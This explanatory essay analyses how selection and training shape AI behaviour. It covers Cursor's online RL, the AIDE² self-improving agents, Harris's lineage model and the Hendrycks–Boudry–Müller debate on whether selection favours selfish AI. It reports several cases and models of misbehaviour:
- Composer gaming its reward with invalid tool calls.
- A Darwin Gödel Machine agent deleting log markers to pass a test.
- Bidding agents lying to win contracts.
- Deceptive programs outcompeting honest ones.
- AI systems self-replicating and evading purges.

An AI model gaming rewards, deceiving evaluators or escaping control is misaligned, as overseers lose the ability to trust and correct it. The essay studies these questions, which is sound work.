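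When training and selection push the same behaviour in opposite directions, training will usually have the larger effect in the short run. Selection has more influence over behaviour that developers do not measure or that they all treat the same way. It can also continue after a developer stops training a model, because old versions and copies of open models remain in use.

The difference in speed affects how easily people can correct a mistake. A bad training objective can change a model within a day, but the developer can restore the previous version just as quickly. A habit that spreads through thousands of companies' prompts takes longer to become common, but no single owner can withdraw it.

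### When usage data become training data

Many systems combine selection and gradient training, because developers train on the behaviour of the people who chose their product. OpenAI, for example, used thumbs-up ratings in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Cursor also trains on its users' behaviour, with a much shorter delay between collecting the data and updating the model.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

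0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore gets more reward by staying silent when *p* is below 25 percent. After training with a more complicated reward, it made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by a factor of 1.28. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the total number of accepted suggestions probably changed little, and most of the benefit came from fewer interruptions.

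Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result before releasing it. In an A/B test, 2.28 percent more of the model's edits remained in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

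Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores in this loop. Cursor had discarded examples with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

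Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test. That is plausible for programmers, who notice when no code appears, but less so where customers cannot judge the work. Cursor's staff also corrected the reward themselves. If they had relied on customers leaving, the correction would have taken longer, and departing customers would not have identified the cause.

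Selection can also change the training signal, because users who leave stop providing feedback. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users who approve of 80 percent of flattering answers and 100 who approve of only 40 percent. Both groups approve of 60 percent of frank answers. Overall approval is 60 percent for either style, so training does not favour flattery. If half of the second group leaves, approval of flattering answers rises to 67 percent, and training begins to reward flattery even though no user's preferences have changed.

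### Telling the two contributions apart

With full usage records and tests of every version, the Price equation can separate selection from training in such a loop, but the result depends on the interval between tests. With a release every five hours, a monthly comparison could span 144 versions. The transmission term would then include Cursor's choices of which versions to release, even though those choices are selection among versions. To measure their effect, an observer would also have to test the rejected versions.

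Outsiders rarely have such records, but they can learn something from how behaviour changes. If average behaviour moves beyond the range of all the old versions, selection among them cannot fully explain the change, and somebody must have trained or introduced a new one. A sudden change for everyone who uses one product suggests an update, while a gradual change in the average suggests that users are switching if each product's behaviour stays the same. The fall in Composer's rate of editing could be traced to training because it appeared within one product as its versions changed.

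An experiment could measure the contributions directly by separately controlling whether the models keep training and whether users can switch. Suppose it produced these changes in average flattery, in percentage points.

| | Users stay with an assigned product | Users may switch |
|---|---|---|
| Models stay fixed | 0 | +2 |
| Models keep training on feedback | +3 | +7 |

In this invented example, selection alone adds 2 points and training alone adds 3. Together they add 7, so 2 points come from their interaction, perhaps because users who dislike flattery leave and no longer influence training. Dividing those 2 points between selection and training would be arbitrary, since both points would disappear if either process stopped.

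## When AI systems design their successors

Most new variants in an AI market come from people, who train models and rewrite prompts, but AI agents now do some of this work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one AI agent rewrites another's code. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent, tested them on AI research tasks and kept seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

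Random copying errors are mostly small and harmful, whereas an AI system designing a successor is trying to improve on the parent and can change almost everything about it. Selection still determines which designs spread, but the designs available for selection depend on what the designer has learned.

### A tree of possible programs

Harris models this process as a tree that starts from one program and branches to every successor that a program might design. The design probability *Q*ⱼᵢ is the chance that program *j*, if it produces a successor at all, produces program *i*. People decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and this amount is the program's fitness, *w*ⱼ. If *n*ⱼ copies of the parent are running, the number of copies of program *i* in the next generation is

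*n*ᵢ = *n*ⱼ*w*ⱼ*Q*ⱼᵢ.

Dividing by the total turns this into the replicator–mutator equation, but with a different kind of *Q*. Careless editing can turn prompt C into prompt A and back again, but a lineage in Harris's tree never returns to an earlier program, so the population never settles into a fixed mix of programs. Fisher's theorem does not apply, because it requires offspring to be as fit as their parents.

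People control only the fitnesses. They can refuse to run a successor, but the design probabilities follow from the programs' own code.

### Fitness over many generations

A program that does well now may design poor successors. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program R and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, P has three descendants and R has two. After ten generations, P still has three and R has 1,024.

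Harris measures this kind of success with the lineage exponent. If one copy of a program has *Z*(*s*) descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is

*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞.

This exponent is the program's long-run growth factor per generation, which is the geometric mean of the average fitness of its descendants in each generation. It is 1 for P and 2 for R. A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. If the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of that program's descendants, however well it is doing at the time.

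Engineers have tried judging AI agents by a few generations of their descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the designers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that an agent's benchmark score was a poor match for its potential to produce better agents, so they judged each agent by the combined performance of its descendants. The earlier *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of all the agents it has produced, and favours parents that score well but have had few children. Such an archive can preserve a mediocre agent that leads to better ones.

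AIDE² offers little evidence on this point, because the same human-engineered agent designed all the rewrites in the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues gave the design work to one of the improved agents, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better designer.

### Why fitness can fall, and how locking prevents it

Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, so the tree is a single line. Fitness along that line can follow any pattern, including a steady decline to zero. Selection cannot stop the decline because every program in a generation is the same. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for all of the change.

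Harris's remedy is locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

The table applies this to a line that starts with a program of fitness 4, where each new design is half as fit as its parent. With locking, a tenth of each program's offspring are locked copies.

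| Generation | Mean fitness without locking | Mean fitness with locking | Locked copies of the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.24 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.42 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3.85 | 93% |

The proof takes any fitness level just below the maximum. The tree eventually produces a program above that level, and its locked copies then grow by more than that factor in every generation. The rest of the population grows more slowly, because programs below the level are less fit and those above it lose at least a fraction *η* of their offspring to locked lines.

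A weaker condition, which Harris calls preservation, requires only that each program has a probability of at least *η* of designing a successor as fit as itself. That successor's descendants can still get worse. This condition also guarantees much less. The long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least *η* times the maximum, which would be only 0.4 in the example, and mean fitness may fluctuate forever.

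Developers can easily approximate locking by keeping old versions. AIDE² similarly keeps its best agent until a rewrite beats it. But the theorem also requires each program's fitness to stay constant. If the tasks change, or success depends on which rivals are in use, a locked program's fitness can change even though the program doesn't. The maximum also covers only programs that some chain of designers would propose, so the population can converge to a fitness far below what is technically possible.

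High average fitness does not protect against rare disasters if a single bad program can cause one. Even when almost the whole population is near maximum fitness, new designs keep appearing, and some may be very bad. Harris shows that when fitness has no upper limit, programs with zero fitness can repeatedly make up a large part of the population while mean fitness grows without bound.

### When deceiving the evaluator pays

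Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. The two traits evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With locking and a limit on fitness, both parts converge to their maximum.

Suppose capability contributes 3 to fitness and successful deception adds 1. If honest and deceptive programs of equal capability each start as half the population, honest programs make up 5 percent after ten generations. If deception adds only 0.03, deceptive programs still take over, but far more slowly, because the ratio of deceptive to honest programs doubles about every 70 generations.

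The result depends on deception increasing fitness. If evaluators caught most lies and cut the liars' computing power, honesty would have the highest fitness and, by the same theorem, selection would favour it. Programs in Harris's model also cannot communicate, combine their code or adjust their designs to what evaluators have noticed. Adding these abilities could strengthen or weaken the result.

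Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective, automated tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. If human judgment doesn't influence which programs reproduce, they gain no advantage by fooling people. Harris accepts that programs might still engage in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended work.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the log markers that the test relied on. The score wasn't based on conversation with the agent or anyone's impression of it, but it would still have misled anyone who trusted it.

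Hidden tests may reduce reward hacking. The research agents in AIDE² saw one set of scores while they worked, but the system used data hidden from them to decide which rewrites to keep. On a separate set of programming tasks, reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 percent during the run, compared with 39 percent for the human-engineered agent. A plausible reason for the fall is that rewrites that merely exploited the visible scores would have done badly on the hidden data. But this is one run, and the final agent still cheated in nearly a third of cases.

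Some traits are also harder to test automatically than others. It is easy to check whether code runs, but much harder to check whether an assistant will keep a secret next year. An untested trait can change because it is correlated with a tested one.

### Three modes of adaptation

Harris's model describes where a population of self-designing programs ends up, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Lo and Zhao, examines how fast it gets there. The paper uses the probability-matching model with two possible actions and measures failure to adapt by growth regret, the growth lost through a wrong split between them.

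In the paper's numerical example, the first action used to succeed 40 percent of the time and now succeeds 60 percent of the time. One individual in 10,000 already follows the new best split, and the rest follow the old one. The population can adapt in three ways.

| Mode | How behaviour changes | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations until regret falls by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better lineage gains share | 2*Δ* = 0.16 | 145 |
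| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, and its offspring inherit the improvement | −2 ln(1 − *λ*) = 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | The other lineage also tries out new candidates before learning | −2 ln(1 − *λ*) + 2*G* = 0.82 | 6.2 |

Here *Δ* is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, 0.081. The learning rate *λ* is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning closes in each generation, and it is 10 percent in the example. *G* is the gain from search. Each candidate closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a limit *ρ*, and an evaluator keeps the best one. The example uses a single candidate and a *ρ* of 0.5.

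Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the right behaviour is rare at first. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations, and if no lineage has it, selection alone never produces it. Learning and search do not have this problem, because a poorly adapted lineage can change its own behaviour.

Learning is not always faster, however. The ranking in the table holds in the long run only if

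*λ* > 1 − e^(−*Δ*),

which is 7.8 percent in the example. With a learning rate of 1 percent, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, compared with 145 for a population that never learns. Slow learning makes the two lineages more alike, so the better one loses its growth advantage before learning has closed the gap.

More candidates always speed up adaptation in the model, but each one helps less than the last. Two candidates reduce the time from 6.2 to 4.9 generations, five to 4.1 and ten to 3.9. When *ρ* is 1, so that a single candidate can come arbitrarily close to the best behaviour, *G* equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* for *n* candidates and grows without limit as *n* increases. When *ρ* is smaller, *G* cannot exceed −ln(1 − *ρ*), because even the best candidate leaves part of the gap to the best behaviour.

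If each candidate uses resources, an agent should therefore limit how many it tries. When a candidate takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, total use is lowest with nine candidates if *ρ* is 1, five if it is 0.5 and three if it is 0.2. An agent that minimises its resource use thus searches less on harder problems, where each attempt achieves less.

These speeds are optimistic for real systems because every candidate in the model is an improvement. In AIDE², 92 of the 99 rewrites failed to beat the best agent found so far, and some did not run at all. But the model also keeps the learning rate and the reach of each candidate constant. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can also rewrite their own procedure for proposing improvements. If that procedure gets better with each generation, adaptation could accelerate in a way the model cannot represent.

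### Faster search for the wrong target

Search and learning help only if the evaluator favours the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator with a wrong target. The agent approaches that target exactly as fast as it would the right one, and more candidates bring it there sooner. Its measured regret falls to zero, but its true regret settles at a positive value that further search cannot reduce.

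Suppose the best split is still 60 percent but the evaluator rewards 90 percent. The agent's true regret ends up at 0.311, nearly four times the 0.081 it had before it started to improve. If the evaluator rewards 65 percent instead, the agent gets close to the right behaviour, with a regret of only 0.005.

Selection can correct the error if some lineage still has the right behaviour, because that lineage grows faster. But small errors do little damage in each generation, so selection corrects them most slowly and they can persist almost indefinitely. A correct lineage that starts with one individual in 10,000 needs a few dozen generations to reach half the population when the wrong target is 90 percent, and about 1,700 when it is 65 percent.

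If every developer trains towards the same flawed benchmark, there may be no correct lineage to take over. The model also assumes that the environment rewards what people intended. In a real market, users may reward flattery, and selection could then favour behaviour that developers didn't intend, even when their own tests are sound.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests what AI systems design when the goal is to win. Pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing company wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other can meet the deadline but charges $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the facts and counts the false claims.

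After a five-round session, an agent reflects on the result and rewrites its own instructions once. The table gives averages over six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the instructions neither allow nor forbid deception.

| Measure | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns that contain a false claim | 48% | 63% |

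The agents lied in most sessions before they rewrote anything, so the rewriting increased deception that already existed. The gain in contracts is hard to interpret. The client's instructions require it to choose one of the two bidders, so win rates should average 50 percent, but the reported rates before the rewrite average 6 percent for one side and 2 percent for the other.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to win honestly because lying would ruin their reputation. Some of these agents did very well, and Gemini won every contract. But under these instructions Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session, while agents without such guidance made fewer than four. They interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but the measure is a count of lies. The comparison is therefore between agents with different instructions, and it shows little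 about how honest bidders would fare.

The paper concludes that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Testing that would require a population of deceptive agents, a few honest newcomers and a rule by which successful agents spread. In this experiment, no agent copied another and none disappeared. Each agent learned by rewriting its own instructions once, so the change in its behaviour belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The experiment also had no control in which agents rewrote their instructions after hearing a random result, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from rewriting alone.

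The setting favoured lying because the client could not check any claim, and a bidder that won with a false promise never had to deliver the website. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner in 96 percent of sampled cases, but they relied on the same unverified statements. A client that remembered broken promises might select quite different bidders.

Rewriting the six agents raised the average share of turns with a false claim by 15 percentage points. By a rough estimate from the published figures, selection would have added only 1 point if people had copied the rewritten agents in proportion to the contracts each won. Grok 4 had the lowest share of deceptive turns, 48 percent, and won 40 percent of its contracts, while Gemini had a share of 70 percent and won 36 percent. Six agents are too few to establish whether deception and success are correlated, and the estimate ignores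 differences among agents that run on the same model.

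## Does selection favour harmful AI? The argument premise by premise

The bidding agents in the contract experiment lied more after rewriting their own instructions, although no agent copied another. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that copying and competition can also make harmful behaviour common. His two main claims are that natural selection produces selfishness and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. With the remaining steps spelled out, the argument is as follows.

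1. AI systems vary, people copy them, and some spread more than others.
2. Competition weakens people's control over which systems spread.
3. When control is weak, the systems that spread most are selfish.
4. Selection therefore favours AI systems that harm people.

The 2023 paper calls this outcome likely but not certain. Hendrycks (2024) makes a stronger claim in *Introduction to ML Safety*, a set of lecture slides: "Some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection." Misalignment here means an AI's behaviour departs from what people want.

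### Variation and copying (premise 1)

AI markets meet Lewontin's conditions, so this premise is hard to deny. Hendrycks argues that some inheritance remains even when a company trains a model from scratch, because the company reuses architectures, data and training environments that worked before.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet the conditions for natural selection and still be only marginally Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, offspring have one or two parents and differ from them by small random changes. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent merge. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has much less influence under these conditions.

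Borrowing alone does not have that effect. Bacteria also pass genes between species, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. Deliberate design is a better objection, because a developer who understands a change can reject it before any customer sees it.

Selection also needs harmful variants to work on. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) accepts that ruthless agents would probably win a competition among many equally intelligent agents drawn at random from all possible designs. But training is expensive and developers build on what they have, so the post expects them to try only a tiny fraction of those designs, which would make the first superintelligent system a recognisable descendant of today's models. This makes the starting population less alarming, but we can infer little from it about prompts and agent configurations, which anyone can vary easily.

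### Competition and control (premise 2)

Hendrycks describes how a company might give up control in small steps. Its staff first write detailed descriptions for an AI that produces advertisements. After a successful year, they just ask for a new campaign. Later they give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire people, because competitors that do so work faster and companies that refuse lose business.

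The history of AI offers some support, because developers have repeatedly accepted less insight into their systems in return for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models acquired abilities that their developers did not expect.

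But this history concerns control over how a system works, while premise 2 is about which systems people copy. A company that cannot explain its model can still decline to release it. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about plant breeders, who worked for centuries without understanding genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but people still chose what to plant.

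Competition can also improve safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am, which went bankrupt partly because of the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Regulation pushed companies in both industries to improve safety too. Boudry and Friederich accept that regulating AI may be harder, because a general-purpose system can fail in many more ways than a reactor.

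Aviation is a favourable comparison because people hear about crashes and know which airline was responsible. Someone who receives flattering but bad advice may never find out that it was bad. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for faults that customers cannot see, or that harm people other than the customer. It is weaker where customers quickly leave after a failure.

### Selfishness (premise 3)

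Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour need not be intentional. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more offspring without planning to spread its genes.

Two examples illustrate how selection could favour harmful AI. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that a law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones. Suppose both handle 1,000 deals a year, and in 10 of them an undetected offence would bring in an extra €5,000 each. The less scrupulous agent earns €50,000 more and attracts imitators, though a single fine above €50,000 would wipe out its advantage. In the second example, a company has one system that is easy to switch off and another that its daily work depends on. The company is more likely to keep the one it depends on,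 whether or not that system wants to survive.

Animals cooperate mainly with relatives or with partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people, because advanced AI systems might eventually need little from them. Lo and Zhao's insurance model allows an exception, but only while people can restore the right systems and those systems cannot restore themselves.

The main weakness of premise 3 is that it defines selfishness too broadly. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also calls AI systems selfish when they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones. By this standard, a good translation program is selfish if it puts translators out of work. Premise 3 is then nearly true by definition,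 because any system that spreads must have some property that helps it spread. But it no longer predicts that AI will deceive people or resist shutdown.

Boudry and Friederich suggest a narrower meaning of "selfish" for systems that understand their own situation. Such a system is selfish if it aims to continue existing regardless of what its designers want. That aim would be dangerous, but success in a market does not imply that a system has it.

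### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich also accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, but selfishness reliably evolves only in the wild, where nobody guides the process. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI is domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would select against those traits.

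They acknowledge that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred vicious dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. They disagree with him about whether ordinary competition between companies resembles that situation.

A selfish system that understood its breeders' criteria could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument presupposes the selfishness it should explain. A Darwinian explanation would require systems to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers responding effectively.

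That is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness. But selection can also spread traits it did not create, as when users moved to chatbot C and made flattery more common. If training gave one model a tendency to deceive its testers, and that model passed tests that honest rivals failed, the tendency could become common in a single round of releases.

### Selection on components

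Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) questions whether AI systems are the kind of thing that could become selfish. An animal has to survive before it can reproduce, so evolution built its abilities around survival. AI developers instead select parameters, architectures and training procedures for task performance, and the system's own survival is not part of the objective.

Many AI products also lack a lasting self to preserve. A single task may involve dozens of models that start when needed and stop when they finish. Copies of a deployed model can share what they learn through a common update, so the knowledge remains after each copy stops. Drexler concludes that highly capable systems can respond to requests without pursuing goals of their own.

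The argument works better for training than for deployment. Customers keep or drop whole products, and teams often clone complete agent configurations. Drexler accepts that economic pressure could produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour, but treats this as a risk that depends on particular conditions, not as a result of intelligence itself.

Selection on components does not rule out selfishness in Hendrycks's broad sense either. Genes are components of animals, and biologists call them selfish because they can spread even when they harm the animal. If a line in a system prompt led agents to include it in every prompt they wrote, that line would spread even if no agent wanted to survive.

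Drexler also points out that language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and may imitate them in some contexts. Developers can change this imitated behaviour more easily than a drive the whole system depends on. Still, it would mean that some self-interested behaviour was already there for selection to act on.

### Harm without selfishness

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion assumes that selfishness is what makes AI dangerous. Drexler mainly worries that selection will produce systems that are extremely good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms have no interest in their own survival, but they have contributed to addiction and polarisation by maximising engagement.

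*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly finds nothing in the pressures on AI that would create a desire to dominate, and predicts that selection will favour submissive systems that flatter their users. The danger is that a chatbot confirms someone's delusions or unhealthy emotions and makes them more extreme. *Instrumental succession*, which examines a gradual transfer of agency from people to AI, also criticises predictions that model AI on humans and other organisms.

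The conclusion could therefore be true even if premise 3 is false. Flattery spreads the way a domesticated trait does, because users like it, but it can still harm them. Refuting Hendrycks's account of selfishness would not rule out this kind of harm.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a contribution to this dispute by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

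The two scenarios closely match Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues are much less confident that breeders will stay in control. Farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or milk taste, which do not help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI do so. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the argument with a diagram of selection on traits that are or are not linked to controllability.

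By the Lande–Arnold rule for correlated traits, selection for capability weakens control only if more capable systems tend to be harder to correct. Developers can offset this effect by also selecting for systems that are easier to correct.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, offers chess computers as evidence that more capable AI is not harder to control, since they far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to evade its owner. General-purpose agents with access to real tools would provide better evidence. More capable models showed no sign of being worse at keeping confidences on CoworkerBench, but keeping confidences is a different trait from accepting correction.

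Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary for *PNAS*, and the original team replied in July. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare, catastrophic failure. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability would make the problem worse.

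In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals only by their outward traits. They did, but the dogs did not know what the breeder was testing. Boudry classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a case of breeding because people chose its benchmarks, yet one of its agents cheated on a test.

Simulations by Eicher (2026) also suggest that good tests may not be enough to prevent deception. Deceptive beliefs could take over the population even when test accuracy and a model's true value had a correlation of 0.8. Deception fell significantly without a loss of alignment only when evaluators improved, the tests adapted and new variants kept appearing. The simulations support the concern about outward behaviour, but they don't show how often real tests fail.

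Boudry's other answer is that deception requires something to gain. A gene for deceptive wing markings spreads if the markings fool predators, but Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone. That claim about language models is too strong. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o partly because test users liked it, so pleasing people did affect which version spread. A model that falsely but convincingly claims to have finished a task could gain customers in the same way, without any wish to deceive them.

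Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in demonstrations, which is not evolution but could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but they disagree about urgency and about how far to rely on the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused.

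If such agents did escape, attempts to remove them would favour the ones that were hardest to find. Suppose a purge deletes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half of the copies of a resistant variant. If one copy in 1,000 is resistant at first, resistant copies make up 5 percent of the population after one purge and 71 percent after two. The two purges would still shrink a population of a million to about 350 if the survivors did not multiply in between. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

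### Is a market a breeder or an ecosystem?

Most AI systems compete for millions of users, rather than staying in a laboratory or running uncontrolled on the internet. Much of the disagreement depends on how to classify those users' choices.

Müller and colleagues think such a market looks more like ecology than husbandry, especially for models that anyone can download. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement and criminals for offensive ability. Boudry calls this breeding with many breeders. No central programme produced medieval crop varieties, and thousands of dog owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. Boudry thinks diverse tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

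In his account of domestication, Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they prefer without intending to change the breed. Unconscious selection describes how users choose chatbots better than either side's category does. Each person who switched to chatbot C did so deliberately, but nobody set out to make flattery more common.

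Boudry is right that people's preferences give this process a direction, and that conflicting tastes can cancel out. If half of all users prefer formal answers and the other half prefer casual ones, neither style has to take over. But some traits, including ones nobody wants, help a product with every kind of user, so varied tastes don't cancel their effect. Suppose two equally good chatbots each have 100 users and attract no new ones. One is easy to leave and keeps 90 percent of its users each month, while the other is hard to leave and keeps 95 percent. After a year they have 28 and 54 users, so the second has 66 percent of those who remain.

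Calling the users breeders therefore explains the spread of warmth or low prices better than it explains the spread of lock-in. A company may design lock-in deliberately, in which case the company is the breeder. But lock-in would spread just as well if it arose by accident from how customers integrated the product into their work.

Control over copying also varies within the market. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it ran every copy, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall files that other people have downloaded. Unlike in Tierra, someone still decides to run each of those copies, but no single person can stop the whole lineage.

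Market choice is most like breeding when one company controls all the copies, customers can see the trait, and those same customers are the ones it harms. The more of these conditions fail, the more the market resembles an ecosystem. A popular coding assistant that often breaks its users' programs meets all three, and it will probably lose users to competitors. An open-weight agent that overloads other people's websites meets at most one. Competition may favour it even if the agent has no selfish motive and people choose every copy.

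### Rana and Singh's five properties

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, the last contribution to the exchange, consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They propose assessing whether a deployment contains an evolutionary loop by looking for five properties:

- autonomous replication, or the creation of new instances
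- persistence of prompts, memories, code or other traits that later instances inherit
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- selection pressures, such as rewards, benchmarks, engagement or market performance
- access to an environment through browsers, cloud services, robots or other tools.

The table applies them to a chatbot that one company runs, a public library of fine-tuned models, and a population of agents that rewrite their prompts and replace failed members automatically.

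| Property | Company chatbot | Library of open fine-tunes | Agents that rewrite prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Limited: servers add copies within the company's limits | No: people make and run the copies | Yes |
| Inherited traits | Yes, from one version to the next | Yes, through weights and adapters | Yes, through prompts |
| Variation | Yes, when the company retrains it | Yes, from many independent developers | Yes, without human editing |
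| Selection | Yes: ratings, tests and subscriptions | Yes: downloads and reuse | Yes: profit or another score |
| Access to an environment | Depends on its tools | None while stored; depends on the user once running | Depends on the agents' permissions |

The chatbot, the library and the prompt-writing agents all have inheritance, variation and selection, so those properties alone do not distinguish a breeder from an ecosystem. The difference is whether the loop can continue without a person's decision. The chatbot's loop requires a decision by the company at every release, and the library's depends on the decisions of thousands of developers. The prompt-writing agents' loop can run unattended until somebody stops it.

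The arithmetic market, whose agents had no tools, also shows that a population can evolve without access to an outside environment. Such access, the fifth property, tells regulators more about how much damage a population could do than about whether it is evolving. Rana and Singh do not rank the properties or say how many should trigger controls, so two regulators could reach different verdicts on the same chatbot.

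The proposed limits would bar high-impact agents from acquiring cloud resources or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require each variant to carry a digital signature that lets somebody revoke it. Developers would also test whether shutdown still works in unfamiliar conditions. A company could apply these rules to its own agents fairly easily, but revocation would be much harder for open fine-tunes that people have already downloaded.

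These limits mainly address self-copying, and a flattering chatbot could satisfy all of them and still reach hundreds of millions of people. Rana and Singh also propose that developers keep lineage records for prompts, memories, adapters, merges and deployment settings. In cases like this, those records would help an auditor use the Price equation to tell whether users' choices or developers' changes were making a harmful trait more common.
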